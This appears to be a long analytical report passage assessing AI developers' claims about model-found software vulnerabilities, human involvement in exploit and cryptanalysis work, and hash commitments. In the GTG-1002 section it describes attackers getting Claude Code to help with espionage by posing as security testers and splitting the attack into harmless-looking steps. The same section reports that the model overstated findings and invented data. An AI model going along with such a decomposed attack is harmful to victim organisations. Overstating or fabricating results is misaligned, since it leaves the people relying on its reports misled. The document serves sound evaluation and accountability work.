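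In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors would validate every report by hand before it was sent. They added that this might have to change and promised to announce any change in advance. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 unvetted reports, 71% of all those disclosed, and explained that the maintainers concerned had asked for them. This exception is reasonable, since some maintainers may prefer raw output to a long wait, but it means that most of the disclosed "vulnerabilities" have never had the check that made the April reports credible. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) described 5,276 findings as validated, real and unique, but that figure is only the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger minus duplicates and withdrawals.

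At later stages, the dashboard counts 3,635 reports as acknowledged, which means a maintainer replied, possibly to reject the report. It also counts 733 issued identifiers, only some of which are public so far. The identifiers outnumber the patches because one flaw can receive both a CVE and a GHSA, and can receive them before anyone fixes it.

The 629 patches are the hardest of these figures to inflate, since somebody outside Anthropic had to decide that the code needed changing. Anthropic calls patches a more reliable measure of impact than its count of confirmed findings, though a slower one. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, with only 15 new ones since September. These figures come from the ledger, which may record fixes more slowly than the dashboard, where the count rose by 208 over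 about the same period.

### The November correction

In early October, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. A month later, the dashboard showed 3,225 direct reports. Anthropic says the totals for all reports, direct reports and acknowledgements fell in the November update because it stopped counting many reported findings that duplicated its other findings, along with some it had withdrawn.

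The ledger now lists 1,654 duplicates. Adding them back to the 3,225 gives 4,879, which fits "nearly 5,000". If most of the duplicates came from the direct reports, about a third of the unverified reports described a flaw that another report had already covered. A maintainer who asked for every report would have had to identify the duplicates without help.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that lowered three of its own totals, but it did not lower the total of 37,966 candidates. The glossary describes candidates as "distinct", but the reports that turned out to be duplicates had presumably been counted as distinct too. Roughly 23% of ledger entries are duplicates, and if the same were true of all candidates, the total would fall to about 29,000. The real proportion could be higher or lower, since nobody has compared most of the candidates with one another.

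### What the "true positive rate" measures

The 94.2% that Anthropic calls a "true positive rate" is precision, the share of reviewed findings that the firms judged real (6,009 of 6,376). In statistics, "true positive rate" normally means recall, so a reader could conclude that Claude catches 94% of the vulnerabilities in open-source software, which nothing on the dashboard supports.

"Real" is also defined generously. The 6,009 include flaws that someone had already reported, and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because they lie outside what the project tries to defend against or in code that an attacker cannot normally reach. Anthropic's reason is that the firms tell it which bugs they have confirmed, whereas it learns the maintainer's view only after sending the report. This definition is a fair way to measure whether Claude invents bugs but a poor way to measure how many new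 and useful reports a maintainer would get, and that share could be far lower. The maintainer of the file-transfer tool curl, for instance, found that 19 of 34 Glasswing reports he had analysed were not vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Garrity doubted the August rate because the ledger then held more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That argument is weak because a finding can be real but unfixed, and Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it only edits the details and publishes a new hash. VulnCheck later asked a better question, which was how the rate had risen to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated.

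New reviews alone cannot explain the rise in the confirmation rate. Between August and November, the published count of reviewed findings grew by 1,368, but the count of confirmed findings grew by 1,433. The count of rejected findings fell from 432 to 367, so at least 65 earlier rejections must have become confirmations or dropped out of the statistics. If the firms had confirmed all 1,368 new findings and nothing else had changed, the rate would have reached only 93.2%. The explanation may be innocent, since firms can change their minds and Anthropic was cleaning up its records in the same update, but its note on that update does not mention the reviewed or rejected findings. The effect is small, a percentage point or two, and matters mainly as a reason not to treat the rise as evidence that the model improved.

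### From reviewed findings to all candidates

Applying the 94.2% rate from the reviewed findings to all 37,966 gives an estimate of about 35,800 real vulnerabilities. That estimate is sound only if the reviewed findings resemble the rest. They may not, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity rather than picking them at random.

Without an assumption about the 31,590 unreviewed findings, the data give only bounds on the number of real findings. It could be anywhere from 6,009 (16% of all candidates), if none of the unreviewed findings is real, to 37,599 (99%), if all of them are. Reviewing more findings narrows this range only slowly, and new candidates have lately arrived much faster than firms can review them. The share reviewed fell from 19% in August to 17% in November.

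Both ends of the range are implausible. The firms' high confirmation rate makes it unlikely that all the rest are false, but the rejections at curl suggest that some are. The dashboard doesn't provide enough information to calculate where the true number falls within the range.

It is also unclear which way the bias runs. Severe findings may come with better evidence, such as a working exploit, in which case the unreviewed findings would hold up less often than the reviewed ones. But if the model exaggerates, its mistakes would get high severity ratings, and the unreviewed findings would hold up more often. The May figures allow a rough check. Reviewers had confirmed 1,587 of 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and 1,726 of 1,900 at all severities. By subtraction, they had confirmed about 139 of 148 lower-rated findings, or 94%, so these held up at least as well as the severe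 ones. This is mildly reassuring, but 148 is a small sample, Anthropic had assessed a few of the severe findings itself, and nobody outside the company knows how it chose the 148.

The same problem affects a projection in the May post. Reviewers had confirmed that 1,094 of the 1,752 findings they checked (62.4%) were real and at least high in severity. Anthropic applied this rate to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and projected nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities. Without assuming that the reviewed findings were typical, one can conclude only that the number was between 1,094 and 5,544.

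OpenAI avoided part of this difficulty in October, when it ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the system produced 2,300 candidates and reproduced 1,700 of them, or 74% of the total. That is a lower bound on the share that are real, since some of the other 600 may be real bugs that the system failed to trigger. However, OpenAI's own automated pipeline reproduced the bugs, and no outside firm is mentioned, which weakens the evidence. The run also yielded 948 working exploits that turn an ordinary user into an administrator. These are better evidence than the 1,700 reproduced bugs, because an exploit that gives control of the machine is hard to dispute. Some may exploit the same bug, as nearly all of Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits did, so the number of exploitable flaws could be lower than 948.

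### The 198 reports

Anthropic's April claim of thousands of severe vulnerabilities depended on a sample of 198 reports that contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors gave the same severity as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if these results held for the remaining findings, the company would have over a thousand more critical-severity vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

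A sample of 198 reviews is large enough to be usable, although Tom's Hardware objected that Anthropic was only extrapolating from it. If Anthropic had drawn the reports at random, the 95% confidence interval for exact agreement would run from roughly 84% to 93%, and it would be nearly the same whether the sample represented five thousand findings or fifty thousand. The claim of "thousands" would hold even at 84%.

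However, the interval accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and this sample wasn't random because Carlini and colleagues sent the highest-severity bugs to the contractors first. They also measured agreement about severity rather than the share of reports that are real, which *Mythos and Cybersecurity* had pointed out was missing.

The larger sample in May shows that the April interval was a poor forecast. Reviewers upheld only 62.4% of the model's severe findings as "high or critical", which is an easier test than exact agreement because a critical finding lowered to high still passes. Excluding false alarms raises the rate to 69%, still far below 84%. The two measures are not identical, and the April sample may have included some milder findings, but a random sample of 198 would be very unlikely to produce a gap this large by chance. To Anthropic's credit, its May projection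 used the lower rate.

By November the dashboard had a full table of severity ratings for 1,868 findings, with Claude's first ratings as rows and the outside firms' ratings as columns.

| | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude: critical** | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| **Claude: high** | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| **Claude: medium** | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
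| **Claude: low** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

Claude and the firms agreed exactly on 88% of these, almost the same as in April. Most of the agreement comes from the 1,079 findings that both rated high. A reviewer who rated every report high without reading it would have agreed with the firms 65% of the time.

Agreement is much worse on critical ratings, the ones that make headlines. The firms upheld 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, or 56%. They lowered most of the others by only one level, so 93% of the 302 were still serious flaws. But anyone who repeats Claude's count of "critical" vulnerabilities should expect firms to reject the label in nearly half the cases. Across the whole table, the firms rated 189 findings critical, compared with Claude's 302.

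The November table probably also makes Claude's severity ratings look more accurate than they were. In it, the firms kept 1,373 of Claude's 1,430 high or critical findings at those levels, or 96%. In May, the figure for valid findings was 69%. Reviewers had by then lowered 493 such findings to medium or below, but the November table contains only 57 downgrades. Unless the firms later raised their ratings for hundreds of findings, most of the May downgrades are missing from the table.

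The likely reason is that the table covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which are less than a third of the 6,009 that firms have confirmed. Anthropic reports the most severe findings first, so a finding that a firm lowers to medium moves down the queue and may never reach the table, while one whose rating the firm upholds goes ahead. This filtering would produce high agreement even if the model exaggerated severity quite often. A larger sample does not solve the problem by itself, since the 1,868 findings in November were filtered more heavily than the 1,752 in May.

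Maintainers have judged the findings more harshly than the firms have. Garrity compared severity ratings for the findings in the August ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says the ratings differ because projects have their own severity rules, which Claude does not see when it rates a finding.

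### Crash detectors and logic flaws

A reviewer's opinion hardly matters for memory errors that AddressSanitizer can detect. This tool, which Carlini and colleagues relied on, surrounds each block of memory that a program requests with forbidden zones, and marks the block itself as forbidden once the program releases it. If the program touches forbidden memory, the tool stops it and prints where this happened. Even a model that completely misunderstands the code has to supply an input that causes such an error, and anyone can run that input again.

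This makes false alarms very rare for memory errors. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic submitted 112 bugs after testing the earlier model Opus 4.6 on Firefox, and all of them were real. A random sample of that size with no false alarms would only show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below about 3%, but that is already excellent. A few cases remain doubtful because a test program may call a library in a way that no real application would. The error is then real, but a maintainer may fairly deny that it is a vulnerability.

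A logic flaw sets off no such alarm. A reviewer can recognise one only by knowing what the program was supposed to do, which is often not written down. A model can guess this wrongly and report intended behaviour as a flaw.

Anthropic's later work on logic bugs used patches in place of a crash detector. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 old logic bugs from four projects, including the database SQLite. The model got the unpatched code. Researchers ran its inputs on both the unpatched and patched versions, and credited it with a bug if the outputs differed. Because the patched version provides the correct output, this check is nearly as objective as a crash. Reading the code without hints, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs. But it could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run without penalty, so the test measures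 recall but not precision.

A new logic bug has no patch to compare with, so the researchers used a language model to judge the 316 bugs that the same runs found outside the original set. Anthropic found that 189 of these were already fixed or known to maintainers, which is good independent evidence that they are real. A language model's judgement was the only evidence for the other 127 when Anthropic began reporting them.

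The dashboard's 94.2% combines memory errors and logic flaws. About 70% of the roughly 95 CVE records it had listed publicly by November concern memory errors. If the reviewed findings had the same mix and the firms confirmed every memory error, the precision for everything else would be about 81%. If memory errors made up 90% of the reviewed findings, it would be only 42%. Neither figure is an estimate, because Anthropic does not publish the mix. But a rate in the nineties is compatible with quite poor performance on logic flaws, and it would fall if the unreviewed candidates contained a larger share of them.

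### What a random audit would cost

Reviewing a small random sample would replace most of this guesswork. To estimate the precision of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, auditors would need a sample of size 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05², where p is the unknown precision. The required size is largest when p is one half, at about 384, and correcting for the limited number of candidates reduces it to 380.

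If the auditors confirmed 228 of the 380 sampled candidates, or 60%, the interval for the share of unreviewed candidates that are real would be about 55% to 65%, or 17,400 to 20,500 findings. Adding the 6,009 already confirmed gives 23,400 to 26,500, or 62% to 70% of all candidates, compared with the present bounds of 16% and 99%. An audit of only 100 candidates would still give the share among unreviewed candidates to within about 10 percentage points.

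The firms could manage this. Their total of reviewed findings grew by about 20 a day between late August and early November, and at that pace 380 reviews would take 19 days. Some findings that look dangerous would have to wait while the firms reviewed 380 mostly ordinary ones. A delay of about three weeks seems modest, and the real flaws among the 380 would still go to maintainers afterwards.

The arithmetic applies only if the draw is honest. Anthropic would need to finalize the list of candidates first and let an outsider choose the random numbers, so that nobody could leave out embarrassing candidates. The auditors should not see Claude's severity ratings. They should separately count duplicates, flaws that maintainers would not fix, and cases they could not decide, since each of these can change the result by more than the sampling error. To compare memory errors with logic flaws, the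 auditors would need a sample of up to 380 from each group, because a single sample might contain only a few dozen logic flaws.

The audit would produce a handful of totals. Anthropic could publish them the day the audit ended, without waiting for any disclosure window to close, because it would not have to name a project or describe a flaw.

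## Developers' accounts of human involvement

Even an accurate count of real flaws would not show how much of the work people did. Developers often call their models' work "autonomous", but the word can describe a model that worked for a week without human involvement or one that completed a single long step between two human decisions. Outsiders rarely see the work, so they have to rely on the developer's account.

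### Eight places where people can act

The first two columns of this table apply to any claim. The other two give the answers that Carlini and colleagues published for two of Anthropic's April cases.

| Stage | Question to ask | FreeBSD exploit | Browser exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing targets** | Who picked the software, and which other targets yielded nothing? | Staff picked the system, the model ranked its files | Staff picked the browsers |
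| **Building the scaffold** | Who built it, and how long did it take? | Staff, hours not given | Staff, hours not given |
| **Prompting** | What were the exact words? | A general request to find a flaw and write exploits, paraphrased | Same general request for the search, later prompts not given |
| **Steering mid-run** | What did people tell the model after it started? | Nothing | Nothing until it had a basic attack |
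| **Filtering output** | Who threw out bad reports, and how many? | The model, then staff; number not given | The model, then staff; number not given |
| **Confirming the flaw** | Who reproduced it? | Contractors, under the usual procedure | Not described |
| **Raising severity** | Who turned a weak attack into a strong one? | The model | Staff and the model together |
| **Writing the report** | Who explained the flaw? | The model drafted it, staff wrote the public account | Not described |

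Which stages of human involvement matter depends on who is asking. A criminal has to choose a target and set up the model, but can skip the report and test an exploit by running it. Anthropic's use of people to filter and write up findings should therefore do little to reassure someone worried about attacks. A company hoping to replace its security reviewers should care much more about those stages, because Anthropic was paying outside firms to do that work. The startup XBOW also had people review its system's findings before submitting them.

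The FreeBSD account is the clearest of Anthropic's claims because Carlini and colleagues define "fully autonomously" to mean that no human took part in finding or exploiting the flaw after the initial request. The model scanned hundreds of files over several hours and delivered a working exploit. They paraphrase the prompts, so a reader can't completely rule out a useful hint, though they say they used the same scaffold as for OpenBSD. They say this flaw was unusually easy to exploit because the defences that normally stop such an attack happened not to cover the faulty code. The case is decent evidence of unaided work on a fairly simple exploit.

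The browser account is harder to interpret because staff "worked with Mythos Preview" to make its basic attacks more severe. One resulting attack lets a malicious site read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Another is a web page that lets the attacker write to the core of the operating system. Elsewhere, the post lists a browser attack that escapes the sandbox among the exploits the model wrote "autonomously". These may be different exploits, or "autonomously" may cover only the first part of the work. "Worked with" could mean one request for something more damaging or a week of expert design, and the post doesn't describe the joint work in enough detail to tell which.

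Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. This suggests that the person writing the prompt needs little expertise, which matters a great deal for misuse. But Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried this, how many got no exploit, or whether they used a scaffold that specialists had built.

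### The cost of a run and the cost of a search

Human involvement also affects what a discovery costs, because someone has to pay for the failed runs and sort through their output. The better estimate of what it costs to find a flaw like the one in OpenBSD is therefore the cost of the whole thousand-run search, just under $20,000. The successful run alone cost under $50, which understates the cost of the discovery by a factor of about 400.

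The $50 figure covers only the cost of running the model once somebody has pointed it at the right file. It is useful to someone planning to repeat the discovery, but not to someone estimating an attacker's budget.

Even the $20,000 is only a rough guide to what another searcher would spend. If one run in a thousand found the flaw, the best estimate is that they would also need about a thousand runs, but one success is very little data. If the runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% confidence interval would be about 180 to 40,000 runs, or from under $4,000 to nearly $800,000. That assumption is only approximately true, because Anthropic assigned its agents to different files.

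Divided among all the findings, the search would have cost about $500 for each if there were 40 besides the published flaw. However, Carlini and colleagues say only that there were "several dozen" others, not how many a reviewer confirmed, and they rate the published flaw as the most critical. The total also leaves out staff time and any searches of other projects that found nothing worth showing.

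Counting failed attempts raises the cost per success much less for exploits of known flaws. Carlini and colleagues put their two published Linux exploits at under $1,000 and under $2,000, and each took a day or less. More than half of the 40 attempts succeeded, so if failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, counting them would at most double the average cost per success.

### HAWK and AES

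Anthropic gave a fuller account of human involvement in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes how Mythos Preview found weaknesses in the mathematics of two cryptographic methods, rather than in software that uses them. Neither of the resulting attacks threatens a system in use, so Anthropic did not have to wait for anyone to install a patch. It told the designers of one method in June 2026 and published both attacks on 28 July.

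HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check that a message comes from its claimed sender. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers, and the American standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard. The attack reduces the expected computation needed to recover a secret key for HAWK-256, a small version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack.

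The other target was AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study weaker versions with fewer rounds. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, mainly by removing a step in which the attacker had to try 256 possibilities. The attack would still require the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which is far too many to be practical.

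| | HAWK | Seven-round AES |
|---|---|---|
| **Human input** | Occasional guidance from one researcher | A scaffold and a handful of short messages |
| **Time to find the attack** | About 60 hours, including checks | About a week |
| **Cost of using the model** | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |
| **Human checking** | Not given | Two researchers for nearly a month |
| **Released** | Paper and working code | Paper and the model's reasoning in one session |

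Anthropic's post says in one place that the model found the AES attack "fully autonomously" and in another that it did so "almost entirely autonomously". But it also quotes the researcher's messages verbatim, so readers can judge how much the researcher contributed.

At first the model did not seriously try to attack AES, because it considered the cipher too well studied. The researcher complained that models "tend to think it is impossible", and the model rewrote its own scaffold to look for new ideas. The researcher then asked why it wasn't attacking seven rounds. Anthropic counts "just three substantive prompts" after that. The researcher used one to tell the model to look for new attacks, another to refuse its request to switch to a different cipher, and the last to tell it to ignore easy results.

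None of these messages contained any mathematics, so the claim that the model came up with the key idea itself looks sound. But the researcher steered the work by choosing the target, refusing to let the model abandon it and deciding which results were worth having. Judging from Anthropic's account, the model would probably have given up without this steering.

The HAWK researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Anthropic says the human input was mostly project management, such as guidance on how to track ideas and which software libraries to use for checks. It calls the work "semi-autonomous", which seems fair, but it does not quote any of the researcher's messages.

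The released AES reasoning covers the session in which the model found its main idea, so readers can check whether anyone suggested the idea during that session. But the model began by reading what earlier agents had found, and most of the roughly one billion tokens (words or parts of words) produced by the whole project are still private.

The evidence that the attacks work is much stronger for HAWK than for AES. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the released code should recover a HAWK-256 key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, so anyone with such a machine can test it. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026), a post for the security company Entrust, reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's process. Their withdrawal is strong confirmation, since they had the most reason to look for a mistake in the attack.

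Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptography researcher's blog, points out that the AES attack needs 2⁸⁹ operations, more than anyone can run, and exists only as an analysis on paper, so it is unclear how real the speed-up is. Anthropic says it consulted academics about whether its findings were valid, but the post does not say what they concluded about AES. Anthropic's own researchers, who are not cryptographers, spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the argument and preparing the paper, and the quoted $100,000 does not cover that time.

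Anthropic has more confidence in attacks that can be run. Mythos Preview later found one on 13 of the 24 rounds of another cipher, LEA. Staff can test it by choosing a random key and checking whether the attack recovers it, but a successful test does not show who designed the attack.

People had also contributed to the HAWK result before the model started. Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles had made progress towards an attack, and Van Gent thought only one modest step was missing (Universiteit Leiden, 2026). According to Anthropic, earlier work had proved that a hidden symmetry of a certain kind would allow an attack, but had not established whether an attacker could find one in HAWK. The model read the literature and found one. This earlier work is a reason to expect less from the model on a problem where people haven't done most of the preparation, though it doesn't make the run less autonomous.

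### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic knows what its own staff did, but it had to infer how much of the work people did in an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), says the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The attackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from scouting to attack and the final choice of data to steal. Anthropic claims that the AI did 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work independently.

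Anthropic bases this figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to its model. Its summary post says that Claude made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. The post originally said "thousands of requests per second", but Anthropic corrected this the next day. No human types that fast, so the speed is good evidence that software was sending the requests. It is much weaker evidence about who made the decisions, since a script that follows a person's detailed plan can also send several requests per second.

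It is also unclear what the 80% to 90% is a share of. The full report applies it to tactical work, while the summary post applies it to the whole campaign. The report gives two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and humans for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and humans for five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time in these examples would be between 86% and 99%. The headline figure must therefore include slower human work elsewhere or measure something other than time, such as tasks or requests, but Anthropic doesn't say which.

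The figure probably leaves out a lot of human work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the attack framework was the hardest part and needed intensive human effort. Anthropic also reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the attackers had to check its results carefully. The company acknowledges that it can see only the attackers' use of Claude, so it could not have measured the hours they spent writing code, checking stolen passwords or researching targets without Claude.

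Anthropic published a diagram, a description of each phase and the two examples, but no prompts, logs, code or indicators of compromise (traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that let defenders recognise an attack). The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted by CyberScoop, complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations it has information-sharing agreements with.

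Indicators would help outsiders confirm that the campaign took place, but would reveal little about how the work was divided between people and the model. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cyber defence agency CISA, asked how often people had to intervene and where the model hallucinated, which would be more direct evidence of its autonomy. She also listed prompts, code samples and failures among the missing details. Klein answered some of this. He said that a human reviewed Claude's results before it moved from scouting to testing for weaknesses, and that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. His account is more modest and more believable than the report's claim that the campaign was "largely executed without human intervention".

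Dan Tentler, a security specialist, raised a more basic objection in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). He refused to believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. This is not very convincing, because Anthropic explains that the attackers got Claude to cooperate by pretending to be security testers and splitting the attack into steps that looked harmless. Ars Technica also questions how useful the automation was to the attackers when so few of the intrusions succeeded. That is a reasonable question, but the low success rate doesn't show how much of the work humans did.

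The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sensibly attributes the 80% to 90% figure to "one AI developer". It adds that, as of February 2026, nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real-world cyberattack from start to finish. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, in which people still approved the main steps.

Anthropic published more evidence in its next big case. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company's September threat report includes indicators of compromise and detailed analysis of several campaigns. Anthropic's claim about AI autonomy is still hard to check, however. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the company says that AI "direct execution or orchestration" enabled a majority of the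 operations, and that humans were often overseers. "Enabled" could describe an attack that the model ran or one in which it automated a few important steps.

### Records that would allow a check

For its own experiments, Anthropic could publish complete transcripts with timestamps, including every human message and the failed runs. It would also need to publish the scaffold and the hours staff spent on each of the eight stages. The hours would be self-reported, but outsiders could compare them with the message timestamps. If Anthropic also published usage records showing how many runs it started and how many tokens they used, it would be harder to leave out embarrassing sessions.

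Responsible disclosure is no longer a good reason to withhold the FreeBSD transcript, since the flaw has a patch and Carlini and colleagues have already explained the attack in detail. For unpatched browser flaws, Anthropic could still publish how many messages staff sent, when they sent them and how many hours they worked on raising the severity, because these details would not tell an attacker where to look.

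The GTG-1002 logs are more sensitive because they contain victims' data. Anthropic could let an outside investigator read a random sample of sessions and use a published rule to classify each decision as a person's or the model's. The investigator could then publish the totals without naming any victims. This would test the claim about what happened in the Claude sessions. To measure the work the attackers did elsewhere, investigators would need evidence from the attackers' machines or the networks they broke into.

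## Cryptographic commitments to unpublished findings

A developer that has to keep a finding secret can publish a hash commitment, a short fingerprint computed from the secret document, and later use it to prove that it already had the finding when it published the hash. Anthropic published fifteen of these commitments in April 2026 and now maintains a public ledger with thousands more. They are good evidence about dates and about whether a text has changed, but they provide very little evidence about whether a flaw is real or how a model found it.

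### How a commitment works

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length and always gives the same string for the same document. Real hash functions take too long to work out by hand, but a toy version shows the idea. It numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26 and starts with a total of zero. For each letter of the document, it multiplies the total by three, adds the letter's number and keeps only the last two digits.

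Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program's clock, and her entire report is the word CLOCK. She commits to it as follows.

1. She hashes the report. The total runs 3, 21, 78, 37, 22, so the hash is 22.
2. She publishes the number 22 and sends the report privately to the maintainer.
3. Once the maintainer has patched the flaw, she publishes the report itself (the preimage).
4. Anyone can now redo the sum, get 22 and compare it with the number she published earlier.

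With a good hash function, a match shows that she had exactly this report when she published the number. The toy function can't show this, because SORT also hashes to 22. She could have published the number without finding anything, then waited to see whether somebody fixed the clock or the sorting code. The toy function also doesn't keep her finding secret, because an attacker could hash the name of every part of the program and see which ones give 22.

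A useful commitment has to be hiding, meaning nobody can work out the text from the hash, and binding, meaning the owner cannot swap in another text later. Hiding depends on preimage resistance, which means nobody can feasibly find a document that produces a given hash. Binding depends on collision resistance, which means nobody can feasibly find any two documents with the same hash.

Collision resistance is harder to achieve than preimage resistance because the author of a commitment can use any two inputs that share a hash, while a stranger has to match a particular hash. In the toy system, a stranger must try about a hundred words to find one that hashes to 22. The author has roughly an even chance of finding a matching pair after trying a dozen. For a real n-bit hash, finding a preimage takes about 2ⁿ attempts, and finding a collision takes about the square root of that number.

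A hash function can stop being binding and still hide a document. In 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger announced that they had predicted the next American president, and published a hash of their prediction as proof. They had prepared twelve documents naming different winners, all with the same MD5 hash, to show that MD5 was no longer binding. Nobody had a practical way to compute a preimage from an MD5 hash, so MD5 could still hide a document.

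Carlini and colleagues write that they rely on preimage resistance, and that "for similar reasons" they could not later reveal a different document with the same hash. That second guarantee depends on collision resistance, because the person who might cheat is the document's own author. The slip makes no practical difference because Anthropic used SHA3-224, for which finding a collision would take about 2¹¹² attempts, or more than 160 million years at a billion billion attempts per second.

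An attacker who can guess a document's exact text can confirm the guess by hashing it, even if the hash function is perfect. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the document before hashing it. Without one, a one-line report that names a project and a type of bug might be guessable, but a working exploit or several pages of free text should be unpredictable enough, so the April documents are probably safe.

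### The fifteen April hashes

When Anthropic publishes the file behind one of the April hashes, readers will know that it had that exact file by 7 April. This rules out one kind of cheating, waiting for other people to publish flaws and then claiming to have known about them already.

A published hash proves little about the finding itself. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files "could be empty". None of them is, since the SHA3-224 hash of an empty file begins 6b4e0342 and no April hash matches it. But a file containing one made-up sentence would produce a hash that looks no different from a real report's. Even a detailed report might describe a flaw that doesn't exist, or one that a person found without the model. Checking for these problems requires other evidence, such as a maintainer's patch or records of the session.

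The hashes also cover only about a dozen of the thousands of findings that Anthropic claimed. There are fifteen hashes, but some findings have two, one for the report and another for the proof of concept. Publishing the documents behind all fifteen would support the claim that the model can find serious flaws, but would provide almost no evidence for the claimed number.

Anthropic's dashboard now lists several public flaws that resemble the ones covered by the hashes. The matches in this table are based only on the descriptions, and nobody can confirm a match without the April files.

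| Finding described in April | Hashes | Public flaws that fit the description |
|---|---|---|
| **Browser exploit chains** | 2 | None |
| **Virtual machine monitor** | 1 | CVE-2026-5747 (Firecracker) |
| **Local privilege escalation, FreeBSD** | 2 | CVE-2026-5398 |
| **Local privilege escalation, Linux** | 4 | CVE-2026-31554, CVE-2026-43074 |
| **Phone lock screen bypass** | 1 | None |
| **Remote crash of an operating system** | 1 | None |
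| **Cryptography libraries** | 3 | CVE-2026-34580 (Botan), CVE-2026-5194 (wolfSSL), among others |
| **Linux kernel logic bug** | 1 | None |

The virtual machine monitor flaw is the closest match to a public record. Carlini and colleagues described an unpatched flaw that let a guest system write outside its allotted memory on the host, in a monitor written in a memory-safe language. MITRE's *Out-of-bounds Write in Firecracker virtio-pci Transport* (2026), which dates from the evening of the same day, records an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, Amazon's monitor. In its bulletin, AWS (2026) thanks Anthropic for the report and says that the flaw affects only users who switch on an optional feature, and that no AWS service is affected. If this is the flaw behind the hash, the bulletin is much better evidence than the opened file would be, because it comes from the maintainer and describes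 the extent of the problem.

A 17 July copy of the April post still gave only hashes for all fifteen reports. This doesn't show a broken promise, because Anthropic's 135-day limit for a flaw reported on 7 April ended on 20 August. But one of the cryptography flaws became public on the morning of the announcement, and its report was still unpublished 101 days later, although Anthropic's disclosure policy generally calls for waiting 45 days after a patch before publishing details.

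To open an April hash, Anthropic has to release the original file, even if the flaw is already published on the dashboard. The dashboard's commitments use a different hash function on a differently formatted document, so their preimages can't be checked against the April values. Eight of the fifteen files are proofs of concept, so opening those commitments means publishing attack code. Anthropic might have good reason to delay releasing a web page that takes over the visitor's operating system, even after a patch. It could have avoided this problem by committing only to written reports.

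### Sealing many guesses

A commitment can mislead even when every opened document is genuine. Suppose someone with no talent for finding flaws picks a program with 500 functions, writes a separate report alleging a memory error in each one, and publishes the 500 hashes. Over the next year, other people fix memory errors in five of those functions. He opens the five matching reports, all correctly dated, and never mentions the other 495.

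This trick works best with vague reports. Someone who is only guessing can't supply an input that crashes the program, so including a proof of concept in the commitment mostly prevents the trick. The trick is a greater concern for logic flaws, which a crash can't confirm.

A permanent public ledger is the standard defence against someone who publishes hashes of 500 guesses and opens only the five that prove correct. If he has to list all 500 hashes in one place and can never delete any, readers can see that he opened only 1% of them. The ledger also needs a deadline for opening each entry, or he can claim that the other 495 are still awaiting a patch. If he may withdraw entries, the withdrawals have to stay visible, preferably with their contents.

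### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Each contains a SHA-3-512 hash of a document about one finding. Until Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the entry contains only the hash and a commitment date. Anthropic then adds the discovery date, the status and the severity ratings. When the disclosure window closes, it reveals the project, the type of bug and an identifier that leads to a page about the finding.

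The sealed document contains:

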